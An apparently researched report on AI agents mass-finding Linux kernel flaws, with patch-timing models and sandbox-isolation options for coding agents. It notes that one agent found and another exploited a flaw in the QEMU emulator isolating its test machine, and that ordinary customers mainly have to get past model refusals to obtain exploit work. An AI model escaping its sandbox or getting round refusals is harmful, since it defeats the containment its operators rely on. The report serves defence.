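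Scout agents first chose 5,034 areas of the kernel as most worth auditing. These areas contain about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. Analyst agents read them and flagged 2,308 possible flaws. Triage agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724, about three quarters.

Exploit agents then tried to turn the reproduced flaws into root access. They produced 1,169 working exploits and 291 demonstrations that leaked information from the kernel. Several exploits can depend on the same flaw, so OpenAI compared the variants and the fixes they needed, and counted 948 distinct flaws. The system drafted a patch for each. Human researchers reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

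The test machines ran a standard desktop version of Linux with its usual protections on, including randomised memory addresses and processor features that stop the kernel from mistakenly running code or reading data in an ordinary program's memory. The 948 exploits are evidence that these protections don't reliably stop a capable attacker. But a desktop system usually has more features enabled than a server needs, so some of the flaws may not be reachable on a build machine with fewer features enabled.

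According to OpenNET, an agent working on a suspected kernel flaw kept crashing the test machine. It traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the emulator that kept the test machine separate from its host, and reported that flaw too. An agent at the next stage then wrote an exploit for it. A virtual machine puts a second barrier around the kernel, but that barrier has flaws of its own.

### What a flaw costs

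The run cost about $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers for its models, or $1,280 for each distinct flaw. Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, gives the exact total as $1,213,430 and says the run took about 30 hours. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives ten days for the run and the analysis together. It also reports an earlier run from July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes a comparison possible:

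| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws giving root access | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 |
| Cost per flaw | about $3,090 | about $1,280 |

The second run found 5.7 times as many flaws but cost 2.4 times as much. If the July system had kept finding flaws at the same rate per dollar, it would have found about 390 with the larger budget. That estimate is, if anything, too high, because a search usually finds the easy flaws first. The remaining difference, a factor of at least 2.4, presumably comes mostly from the stronger model, though OpenAI may also have improved the rest of the system.

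For comparison, the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay $20,000 to $70,000 for an exploit of this kind, according to OpenNET. Amprazis uses those prizes to value all 948 at $18.9 million to $66.3 million. Nobody could really sell 948 exploits at those prices, because the prizes are high due to how scarce such exploits used to be. The comparison is more useful as a measure of how far the cost of producing one has fallen.

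The $1,280 excludes the cost of training the model and the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its output. It also includes work that an attacker could skip, since an attacker doesn't need a patch and can stop after the first exploit that works. According to gagarin0, writing a successful exploit cost $359 on average. If that average covers all 1,169 exploits, exploit writing took about a third of the budget, and searching, checking and patching took the rest.

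Finding flaws also takes less labour than it used to. In OpenAI's *Patch the planet*, about the company's programme for fixing open-source software, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits say they used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up an automated bug-finding laboratory in less than a day. They estimate that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks.

### How many flaws work from a restricted environment

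OpenAI also tried the exploits from its single automated run in the environment that Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest in which researchers attack a hardened kernel with a reduced attack surface. OpenNET reports that 21 exploits gained root access there and 25 leaked information. Contestants had demonstrated 26 root exploits there in 2026 up to that point.

The comparison with the 948 flaws that gave root access on a desktop is more encouraging for defenders. If each of the 21 exploits used a different flaw, only about 2% of those flaws also gave root access in the restricted environment. Dividing the cost of the whole run by 21 gives about $58,000 for each exploit that worked there, which is 45 times the desktop average and within the range of the contest prizes.

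The true advantage is probably smaller than 45 times. The agents developed their exploits for a desktop system, and some that failed in Google's environment might work there after more effort, so the 21 exploits are a minimum. The $58,000 is probably more than an attacker targeting only restricted sandboxes would spend, because they would search only the code that such a sandbox can reach and wouldn't pay for the other 927 results.

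Google's environment also differs from an agent sandbox. A coding agent has to compile programs, run test suites and install packages, so its sandbox may need system calls that a contest machine can block. An agent that only runs short calculations might need far fewer. The company could record which system calls its own agent uses during a few weeks of normal jobs and compare that list with what the sandbox allows. Blocking the unused calls might make some flaws unreachable, including ones nobody has found yet.

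We can't be confident that this brings the number to zero. An attacker needs only one working exploit, far fewer than 21. A restricted sandbox on the shared build machine makes a kernel attack more expensive, which helps against most attackers. But even $58,000 is little protection if the release credentials are worth several million dollars to a criminal group.

### Whether the supply is running out

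The kernel has a finite number of flaws at any time, so finding and fixing them should eventually make the rest harder to find. There was no sign of this yet in the October run, which found more than five times as many flaws as the July run, even though maintainers had spent the three months in between fixing and hardening the kernel.

However, the two runs used different models, budgets and kernel versions. A better test would be to run the July system again on the October kernel with the July budget. If it found only 20 flaws, fixes would have removed most of what that model can find, and the 948 would mainly reflect a stronger model's ability to find flaws the July model can't. If it found another 150, the first search would have found only a small share of the flaws within that model's ability. The result would help predict how long the current high rate of discovery will last.

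Another way to estimate the total is to compare two independent searches. Suppose a second team found 500 root flaws, and 100 of them were also among OpenAI's 948. OpenAI's list would then include a fifth of the second team's flaws, which suggests that it includes about a fifth of all the flaws, for a total of about 4,700. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate would probably be too low, because similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

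An estimate of over 13,000 flaws in the whole kernel, extrapolated from the 7% of the code that the agents read, is almost certainly too high. The scouts chose the most promising parts first, and much of the rest is device support that most machines never load.

Developers also introduce new flaws as they add code to every release. A fix can also reveal similar flaws elsewhere. The Trail of Bits engineers built a second system that extracts the pattern of each mistake from past vulnerabilities and searches other code for the same pattern. Defenders can use this to find and fix whole groups of related flaws, but an attacker can build a similar system.

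Even real progress in removing flaws would take a while to hinder an attacker who needs only one exploit. If the cost of finding a flaw is inversely proportional to the number remaining, halving that number would double the cost to about $2,560. Maintainers would have to remove about 94% of the flaws that the October model can find to raise the cost back to $20,000, the bottom of the contest range, and a stronger model could lower it again. An organisation choosing its isolation for the next year or two should assume that the kernel will still have plenty of flaws at the end of that period.

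### What maintainers can absorb

Kernel maintainers have to check every report and proposed fix, whether a person or a program wrote it. A chart that maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman shared before the Kernel Recipes conference shows how many CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws) each kernel release fixed (TechSpot, 2026). The count was about 500 per release between versions 6.9 and 6.19 and is now nearly 2,000.

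The kernel project gives a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, so most of the 2,000 would not give anyone root access. But the project also assigned the numbers freely when the count was 500, so the fourfold rise probably reflects a real change in how many flaws people are finding. With a new release every nine or ten weeks, 2,000 per release is about 30 a day, more than an ordinary security team can assess for its own machines.

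OpenAI writes that maintainers are moving quickly to patch its findings, while Tom's Hardware quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". Both descriptions fit the figures from Radar Digital, which reports that by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, maintainers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, another 43 had fixes in the queue, and 299 were under public discussion. Fixing 61 is fast for volunteer and company developers facing a sudden pile of reports, but it is only 6% of the total, and the count includes flaws that other people had found and fixed independently.

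OpenAI had sent maintainers hundreds of reports and patches by then, starting with the most serious, and planned to send the rest gradually. The gradual pace seems sensible because someone who understands the surrounding code still has to check that each AI-drafted patch fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else. If that takes two hours on average, checking the 948 patches would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Many maintainers share the work, but they also receive reports from others. TechSpot says that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the kernel.

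The bottleneck has therefore moved from finding flaws to fixing them. More spending on searches won't make the build machine safer unless someone also pays for review. The extra searches could make the machine less safe for a time, if the unfixed findings leak or other people find the same flaws.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

Defenders currently get the strongest tools first. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to trusted defenders. In OpenAI's own test, this model completed 95.0% of requests for advanced security work such as developing exploits, compared with 1.5% for the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI's August announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber listed over 400 privilege-escalation flaws in an unnamed "popular operating system kernel".

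The gap between 95.0% and 1.5% reflects the model's refusals rather than a lack of skill, since the July run showed that GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit 166 kernel flaws. An ordinary customer who wants the same results mainly has to get past those refusals. Refusals slow attackers down, but they are a weaker barrier than a lack of skill, and a defender can't tell from outside how well they work.

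Defenders' lead may also be short. In May, Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos, and that it was generally available. He also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. No one has demonstrated that defenders will have a long head start, so an organisation that plans around one would be relying on an unproven assumption.

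Defenders have one lasting advantage, because a fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. Over several years, this could leave the kernel much safer than it was before these models existed. The near term looks worse. When OpenAI published its results, 299 of the flaws were under public discussion with no fix merged or queued, so an attacker could learn about them without paying for a search. Another 545 were neither fixed nor public. Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from its merged fix, which is public, but the fix protects the build machine only once that machine is running a kernel that includes it.

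## How quickly must kernels be patched?

An organisation that relies on a kernel to confine strangers' code should have each relevant fix running within about five days of the flaw becoming public. If no fixed kernel is available by then, it should switch off the faulty feature. If it can't, and attackers have a working exploit, it should pause the agents that can reach the flaw. Normal update schedules are too slow for this. In autumn 2026, users of two of the most common versions of Linux waited 21 and about 26 days for the fix to a critical flaw, and then had to install it and restart their machines.

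### From a public commit to a running kernel

A fix starts as a commit, a recorded change to the kernel's public source code. The kernel's maintainers then copy it into the older versions they still support. Most organisations get their kernel from a distribution, a packaged edition of Linux such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL). According to Ubuntu's *Kernel security and update policy for post-release trees*, its kernel team pulls in updates from the matching version of the original kernel. The distribution then builds and tests its own package. Finally, the organisation tests the package, installs it on all its machines and restarts them.

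The restart is easy to forget, because installing a kernel package only puts new files on the disk. The old kernel stays in memory, flaw included, until the machine restarts. The exposure window is the sum of these delays:

exposure window = wait for the package + own testing + rollout + wait for the restart

The window starts when the flaw becomes public. A cautious planner counts from the day the fix is committed, since anyone can read the commit. For Copy Fail, this makes the window four weeks longer than counting from the announcement.

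The wait for the package is often the longest part of patching. In September 2026, Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, announced that it would start a new two-week kernel release cycle every week. *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps. Fixes collect until a cutoff date. In the first week, Canonical builds the kernels, checks that they start and puts them in a testing channel. In the second, it tests them more thoroughly on certified hardware and then releases them to everyone. A fix that just makes the cutoff therefore takes two weeks, and one that just misses it takes three. Under the previous summer's timetable (Canonical, 2026), security cycles started two weeks apart, so a fix that missed a cutoff could take four weeks.

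Suppose the company with the build machine uses Ubuntu, and a fix just misses the cutoff. If the company tests the package for three days and takes two more to install it and restart, the window is 26 days. Doing those five days of work twice as fast would save only two and a half days. To get well below three weeks, the company has to use the testing channel, choose a distribution that ships sooner, or block the flaw another way while it waits.

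### Why a public fix helps attackers

A commit that fixes a flaw shows which lines of code were wrong and how the developers corrected them. An attacker who compares the code before and after the fix can start writing an exploit without having to search for a flaw. Defenders can't prevent this, because the kernel is open source and everyone gets the fix from the same public place.

AI models now do much of the remaining work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports June results on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can turn known flaws into exploits that run unauthorised code. GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded on 39.5% of the tasks, and the general model GPT-5.5 on 25.95%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, as its October search of the kernel showed.

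In several cases from 2026, a usable exploit was available almost as soon as the vulnerability was disclosed. *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* (Srnka, 2026) described a working script for Copy Fail the day after its disclosure. On 17 November, *CVE-2026-99288 NoisyTCP* (Bailey, 2026) reported a flaw that lets an outsider crash a Linux server. Test code was already on GitHub, and the researcher's own tests had crashed default server setups within seconds to minutes.

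These cases made the news partly because exploits appeared so quickly, so their intervals may not be typical. Many kernel flaws never get a public exploit, but a security team usually can't tell on the first day whether a particular flaw will, and it may have less than a week to find out.

### CISA's catalogue and the federal deadlines

CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, lists flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue when it has evidence that attackers have used them. Security teams use the catalogue to decide what to fix first. It contains more than two dozen Linux kernel flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*.

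On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. As Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, explains, it requires civilian federal agencies to set repair deadlines by risk instead of treating all flaws alike. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, lists four criteria:

- whether the affected system is open to the public
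- whether the flaw is in the catalogue
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- whether a successful attack gives partial or full control

Depending on the answers, an agency has 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to patch a flaw. The three-day limit applies, for example, to a flaw in the catalogue that affects a public system and either allows automated attacks or gives an attacker full control. Weekends count. Most catalogue deadlines used to be 14 to 21 days. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new system fully.

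*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies can disable the affected software or take it off the internet instead of patching it. Without those options, a three-day limit would be unrealistic, since the distribution may not have a patch. CISA does use short deadlines in practice. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, describes one that ended that same week.

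CISA also recommended quick patching for CVE-2026-53362, a flaw that lets code on a Linux machine gain root access. It added the flaw to the catalogue on Thursday 27 August and recommended patching by Sunday 30 August, while it gave agencies until 10 September to patch a flaw in JFrog's package software that it added the same day. The warning still came late, because OpenAI's own agents had used a public exploit for the kernel flaw 39 days earlier, on 19 July. CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of an attack, so a company that waits for the listing will not patch until someone has already been attacked.

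The directive binds only federal agencies, but a private company can borrow its criteria. For kernel flaws, the company should also count any host whose agents run outside code as open to the public. Nobody can connect to the build machine in the example from the internet, so the criteria as usually read would give a kernel flaw on it a longer deadline, even though its agent runs code from strangers.

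### The October TCP flaw

CVE-2026-98432 is a flaw, present since 2016, in the kernel code that sets up incoming connections over IPv4, the version of the internet protocol that nearly every server still uses. An attacker without an account could use it to crash a server or, in one configuration, take full control. Heaton's *Linux fixed this server flaw on 11 October. Check your distribution has* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) give most of the timeline. The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026) covers the first days of November.

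| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Developers fix the flaw in the main kernel source | 0 |
| 15 October | The flaw's CVE record appears | 4 |
| 27 October | Anthropic announces that Claude has written a working exploit, which it keeps private | 16 |
| 29 October | Debian, SUSE, Oracle and Amazon have fixed at least some kernels; Ubuntu and Red Hat have not | 18 |
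| 30 October | Red Hat publishes a temporary network filter | 19 |
| 1 November | Red Hat releases fixed kernels | 21 |
| 6 November | Ubuntu's fix is out | 26 |

The dates of the original fix and Ubuntu's release are both slightly uncertain. Atlas' *Linux's October 2026 TCP Use-After-Free* (2026) dates the fix to 15 October, and the date for Ubuntu's release comes from a post by Lin (2026). Counting from 15 October, Ubuntu took 22 days, about what its schedule implies for a fix that just misses a cutoff.

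The delay angered many Ubuntu users, particularly because the fix was reportedly two lines long and Debian had shipped it weeks earlier. Sneddon (2026), in *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix*, suggests that the new schedule's set testing period caused the delay, even though Canonical introduced the schedule to deliver fixes sooner. The testing channel didn't help much either. On 29 October, 18 days after the original fix, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-98432* still listed the fixes for its main releases as work in progress.

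A single case can't show which distribution generally releases fixes fastest. When CERT-EU issued its advisory on Copy Fail, no distribution had a fixed package.

Severity scores were also a poor guide. Red Hat first rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10, which Heaton attributes to the difficult timing an attack requires. The kernel team rated it 9.8, and Red Hat later raised its score to match. A company that prioritized patches by Red Hat's score would have put the flaw in the slow queue for at least the first two weeks. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a directive that would have avoided part of this problem, though its criteria also depend on early assessments.

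### A model of the exposure window

A simple model shows how much a shorter window helps. Call a flaw relevant if it is public and code in the agent's sandbox could use it to break out or gain root. Suppose relevant flaws arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per year, and each stays open for a time *T*, measured in years. A flaw is open today only if it became public within the last *T*. The average number of such flaws is *rT*, and for random arrivals the chance of having none is exp(−*rT*), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that at least one is open is therefore:

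1 − exp(−*rT*)

With 24 relevant flaws a year and a window of 21 days, *rT* is 24 × 21/365, or about 1.38. The chance that the company has at least one known flaw open on a given day is then about 75%, so it would be exposed on roughly 273 days of the year. With a five-day window, the chance is about 28%, or roughly 102 days.

The figure of 24 is only an illustration. A tightly restricted sandbox might have fewer relevant flaws, and an ordinary container could have many more.

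| Window | 6 flaws a year | 24 flaws a year | 100 flaws a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5% | 18% | 56% |
| 5 days | 8% | 28% | 75% |
| 14 days | 21% | 60% | 98% |
| 21 days | 29% | 75% | almost 100% |

Only the product of *r* and *T* matters, so a company can reduce either one. Cutting the number of relevant flaws from 24 to 6 while keeping the 21-day window has almost the same effect as cutting the window to five days. If a sandbox has 100 relevant flaws a year, even very fast patching leaves it vulnerable more than half the time, so the company should restrict the sandbox before spending more on patching.

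The formula also holds when patching time varies from flaw to flaw, as long as *T* is the average. If all 24 flaws in a year stay open for five days, the chance is 28%. If one of them stays open for 90 days instead, the average rises to about 8.5 days and the chance to 43%. The median is still five days, so a company that reports only its median patching time would miss the increase.

The model's most serious omission is zero-days. Because it counts only public flaws, it would wrongly give a company that patched instantly a risk of zero. The model also ignores that flaws come in batches. If the 24 flaws arrived in six groups of four, the chance with a 21-day window would fall to 29%, but the company would then have four unpatched flaws at once.

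To use an open flaw, an attacker must also get code into the sandbox and have an exploit that works there. The true risk on any given day is therefore lower than the table suggests. But an attacker who can choose when to act needs only one day when a flaw is open, and at 75%, or even 28%, such a day comes soon. The model is therefore useful for comparing policies, but much less useful for estimating how likely a break-in is.

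### Closing the hole before the fix arrives

An organisation can often block a flaw before it can fix it. Canonical aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure where a safe one exists. For Copy Fail, Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) explains that Canonical brought its next security cycle forward to 3 May and meanwhile shipped an update that disabled the faulty kernel module. Few programs needed the module, so most users were unaffected by its removal.

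The best time to remove such a feature is before anyone finds the flaw. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, had left this module out of its kernels because agents didn't need it. Srnka, its head of engineering, advises companies that run untrusted code in containers to block the interface even after patching.

The October TCP flaw was harder to block because servers can't switch off TCP. Red Hat's temporary filter dropped an unusual kind of incoming packet that the known attack needed. The Hacker News reports that Red Hat warned the filter couldn't fully prevent exploitation and might break some software. The filter also protected only the host that loaded it, and traffic between containers on that host could bypass it. That traffic is the main concern on a shared build machine, because the agent's code runs in one of the containers.

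Some people recommended switching off multipath TCP, a feature that lets one connection use several network routes, because Anthropic's exploit relied on it. But Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* points out that the flaw isn't specific to that feature, so a different exploit might not need it. Administrators might also use multipath TCP without knowing it, because programs written in Go 1.24 or later request it by default when they listen for connections. Switching it off would still have stopped the only known exploit, so it seems worth doing as long as the company doesn't record the flaw as closed.

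When no mitigation exists, the company can pause the agents, or let them work only on text and code from its own staff. With 24 relevant flaws a year and a 21-day wait for each fix, agents that paused every time would be idle 75% of the time, so pausing is practical only for the few flaws with a working exploit and no other remedy. The company should decide in advance who can order a pause, since the decision may come up outside working hours.

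### Live patching and its limits

Live patching fixes the kernel while it runs by loading corrected versions of the faulty functions into memory and redirecting calls to them, so running jobs can continue. This can remove the wait for a restart, the last delay before a fix takes effect. That wait may be the longest delay in an organisation that restarts its servers only once a quarter.

Live patching doesn't remove the wait for a fix, because the distribution still has to write and test the live patch. It works best for small changes to a function. A fix that changes how the kernel arranges data in memory is much harder to apply, because the running kernel's memory already holds data in the old arrangement. Vendors therefore supply live patches only for some flaws, and only for the kernel versions they support. The machine still has to restart eventually to pick up the changes that live patches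 don't cover. Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* appears on a site that accurately advertises the company's Livepatch service as a way to "defer reboots".

Live patching also makes it harder to check whether a machine is safe, because the kernel usually keeps reporting its old version number. An inventory based only on version numbers would list a live-patched machine as vulnerable. A company that ignores these warnings out of habit could easily miss a machine where the live patch failed to load.

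### Restarting without stopping the work

Restarting hosts takes time mainly because their running jobs must finish first. Suppose a company has 40 agent hosts, and each needs five hours to finish its current jobs, restart and pass a check. If the company can spare four hosts at a time, patching them all takes ten rounds, or 50 hours. If it can spare ten, patching takes four rounds, or 20 hours. Spare capacity, which a finance department may see as waste, therefore makes patching faster.

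Many companies replace machines instead of patching them in place. They build a new machine image with the fixed kernel, start new hosts from it, send new jobs there and delete the old hosts once their last jobs finish. This prevents small differences from building up between machines, and going back is easy because the previous image still exists. A rule that no host may run longer than seven days also limits how long a forgotten machine can keep an old kernel. The rule works only if someone rebuilds the image with the fixed kernel, because new hosts run whatever kernel the image contains.

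A staged rollout installs the new kernel on a few hosts first and continues only if they stay healthy. The company might start with 5% of its hosts for half a day, then go to 25% for another half-day, and then do the rest. This adds a day to the window but keeps a bad kernel from reaching every machine. Agent hosts suit this method because they run many similar jobs, so a rise in failures on the first few hosts shows up quickly.

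### A fresh sandbox on an old kernel

Agent platforms often create a new sandbox for each job and delete it afterwards. This removes anything an earlier job left behind, but it doesn't update the kernel if the sandbox is a container, because a container uses the host's kernel. A container created today on a host that last restarted in August runs on the kernel loaded in August, however new the software inside the container is.

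A microVM loads its own kernel from an image, so the company has to keep both that kernel and the host's up to date. Some platforms save a running microVM and restore copies of it so that new sandboxes start faster. Each copy runs the kernel that was in memory when the platform saved the original, so the platform has to recreate its saved microVMs after every fix.

Companies that rent sandboxes can't check the host themselves. Srnka suggests asking container-based providers whether they have patched every host kernel and how long their hosts were exposed. These questions favour Srnka's employer, which uses microVMs, but its customers should ask it the same questions, since microVM hosts also run a kernel.

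### The case against haste

Kernel updates can break things. According to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*, an update typically combines security fixes with other bug fixes and support for new hardware, so a company that wants one security fix also gets many unrelated changes. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, rather than to the kernel itself, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. It reached so many machines because CrowdStrike sent it everywhere at once.

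Rushing some fixes can also delay others. Canonical explains in its *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement* that urgent flaws and regressions (new faults in things that used to work) regularly interrupted its earlier three-week cycle and made it hard to deliver some fixes on time. According to Pogorelec, Canonical now refuses to shorten its tests and states that "Expedited releases aren't possible while thoroughly testing every release candidate". This is a reasonable position for a company that supplies kernels to hospitals and banks.

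The case for waiting is less convincing for agent hosts. If a new kernel crashes a host whose agents fix bugs, the company can rerun the jobs on another host. Suppose it takes kernels from the testing channel after one week instead of two, one in 20 of them fails, and each failure loses half a day of agent work. With weekly updates, the company would lose about 1.3 days of work a year. If there are 24 relevant flaws a year, the chance that at least one is unpatched on a given day falls from 60% to 37%, which means about 85 fewer days a year with an unpatched flaw. The failure rate is a guess, but it could be several times higher and the shorter wait would still look worthwhile.

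For a payments database that runs no outside code, the same calculation favours waiting, because an outage costs far more and local flaws matter less. The build machine in the example is awkward because its release jobs need a stable kernel while the agent needs a new one. Moving the agent to its own hosts would let the company patch each at a suitable speed, which is a good reason to separate them even before considering how well the sandbox contains the agent.

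Fast patching carries a risk that the calculation leaves out. A new kernel may start and run jobs normally but ignore a setting that the sandbox relies on. The company should therefore repeat its containment tests on the first few patched hosts before continuing the rollout.

### What to measure and how fast to be

The most useful measure is the average time from a public fix until the last affected host runs it, split into the four delays. The split shows whether the company should change distributions, shorten its own tests or buy spare capacity. The company should also record the slowest case each quarter, because one forgotten host can matter more than saving a day on every other host.

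The company has to check the version of the kernel that is running, not the package on the disk, against the distribution's own list of fixed versions. Distributions copy fixes into older kernels without adopting the newer version number, so Red Hat's fixed kernel for RHEL 8 still has a number starting with 4.18. A scanner that uses only the original project's version numbers would wrongly report that kernel as vulnerable.

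Two further measures are the hours from disclosure to a working mitigation and the share of updates the company had to reverse. If the company never reverses an update, its rollout is probably more cautious than it needs to be.

The deadlines below are a judgement based on the model, CISA's limits and how quickly the distributions actually patched in 2026. They apply only to relevant flaws.

| Deployment | Mitigation in place | Fixed kernel running | Longest time between restarts |
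|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that run outside code on the same kernel as valuable jobs | 1 day after disclosure | 5 days after disclosure, from a testing channel if necessary | 7 days |
| The same agents on separate hosts with nothing valuable | 2 days after disclosure | 3 days after the package's release | 14 days |
| Agents in microVMs | 2 days after disclosure | 7 days after release, for both image and host; 3 days if the flaw is in the virtualisation layer | 30 days |
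| Agents that use only the company's own text and code | When the distribution supplies one | 14 days after release | 30 days |
| A developer's laptop with a coding agent | When the distribution supplies one | 14 days after release | 14 days |

A company on Ubuntu could not have met the first row's five-day limit for the October flaw. In such a case, the company can keep the mitigation in place, move the agents to hosts running a distribution that has the fix, or restrict the agents to trusted input. If it keeps the agents running as before, a named person should accept the risk in writing, with an end date for the exception.

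## Which form of isolation suits which agent?

An agent that runs strangers' code should have its own kernel, either in a microVM or on a separate machine. A container is enough if the agent works only on the company's own text and code, or if nothing else of value runs on the host. But even microVMs failed in 2026. The best-documented failure, PwnEscape, was in a host component that many people would not have counted as part of the isolation boundary.

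Suppose the coding agent runs a test suite, and one test opens a log file on the disk to record its result. The forms of isolation differ in which code handles that system call on its way to the disk. A flaw in that code could give the test's author access outside the sandbox.

### Rules on a single process

The operating system can restrict one program without giving it a separate environment. On Linux, the main tools are seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which limits access to files and some network connections. macOS has a comparable mechanism called Seatbelt.

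When the test makes a system call to open the log file, the processor switches from the test's code to the kernel, which first runs the seccomp filter. The filter can check which call the program is making but not the file's name, because the call contains only a pointer to the name in the program's memory. Seccomp can therefore block all file opening, but it can't allow it in one folder and block it in another. Landlock makes that distinction once the kernel has found the file. If both checks pass, the kernel's file system code and disk driver write the data.

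The host's kernel enforces the restrictions, so every part of the kernel that a permitted call can reach must be free of flaws. The restrictions also apply to any program the test starts, but not to programs outside the sandbox. If a background service accepts commands from any local program, the test may be able to use that service to do things the sandbox prevents it from doing directly.

### Containers

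A container adds a private view of the machine. Linux namespaces give the test its own files, process list and network settings, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. When the test opens its log file, the kernel looks up the name in the container's folders. The request then goes through the same file system code and disk driver as it would without a container.

The company therefore still relies on the host's kernel and on the container runtime, the program that sets up the private view before the test starts. Rashidi gives the example of Leaky Vessels, a 2024 flaw in the widely used runtime runc that a kernel update would not have fixed. Runc left open a reference to a host folder, which a malicious container could use to reach the host's files.

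### User-space kernels

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does most of a kernel's work. The best-known one, Google's gVisor, intercepts the test's request to open the log file and handles it in its own code. It then makes a few requests to the host's kernel, which writes the data. A seccomp filter restricts gVisor to several dozen kinds of system call.

An attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses to reach the host. Google wrote gVisor in Go, which prevents most of the memory mistakes common in C but not errors of logic, such as checking a permission against the wrong file.

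### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the test's request goes to a guest kernel that serves only this sandbox. The guest kernel finds the file and sends the data to a virtual disk. Control then passes from the virtual machine to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. A program on the host, such as Amazon's Firecracker, emulates the disk and calls the host's kernel to write the data to a file.

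An attacker who becomes root in the guest kernel controls one sandbox. To escape it, they need a flaw in the processor's virtualisation features, KVM, Firecracker or some other host code that handles data from the guest. Firecracker emulates very few devices, so it has less code to get wrong than a general-purpose program such as QEMU.

Firecracker has a second barrier in case an attacker takes over its process. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (antiTree, 2026) explains that before Firecracker starts, a helper called the jailer confines it to its own folder, limits its resources and removes its administrator rights. The jailer needs root access to do this, so bugs in it are dangerous. Amazon recently fixed one on ARM processors, where the jailer changed files as root without checking that they were the intended files.

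### Dedicated machines

On a dedicated machine, the test's request takes the ordinary route through the kernel to the disk. The company accepts that it may lose control of the whole machine through a kernel flaw, and keeps only the agent's work on it. The boundary is then the network, including every service that accepts connections from that machine. If the company reuses the machine, it also has to trust the firmware, the low-level software in the hardware, because changes there can survive reinstalling the operating system.

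A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine on hardware shared with other customers. Running the agent on one is a reasonable way to separate it from the company's own release jobs, but the company then relies on the provider to maintain the virtualisation. If the company rents a bare-metal server, it gets a whole physical machine and doesn't share the hardware with other customers.

### What each form costs

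The Firecracker figures below are Amazon's own specifications for a small virtual machine with a minimal kernel. The rest are rough typical values.

| Form | Start-up | Running cost | Compatibility | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on one process | A few milliseconds | Almost none | Uses the software already on the machine; forbidden calls fail | Work if the rules allow access to the driver |
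| Container | Under a second once the image is on the host | Almost none | Nearly all Linux software | Work through the host's driver |
| gVisor | About a second or less | Small for calculation, larger for jobs with many system calls | Most Linux software; some kernel features are missing | Many Nvidia models, through the host's driver |
| Firecracker microVM | 125 milliseconds or less | Under 5% of processor speed and about 5 MB of memory, plus the guest kernel | Nearly all Linux software, including containers inside the microVM | Not in the original design; larger virtual machines can take over a whole device |
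| Dedicated machine | A minute or more in a cloud | None per job, but idle capacity costs money | Everything the hardware supports | Full support |

Start-up time should rarely decide which form of isolation a coding agent uses. If a job takes ten minutes, a 125-millisecond start is about 0.02% of it, and even a two-second start is only 0.3%. Start-up time matters more for an agent that runs hundreds of one-second calculations.

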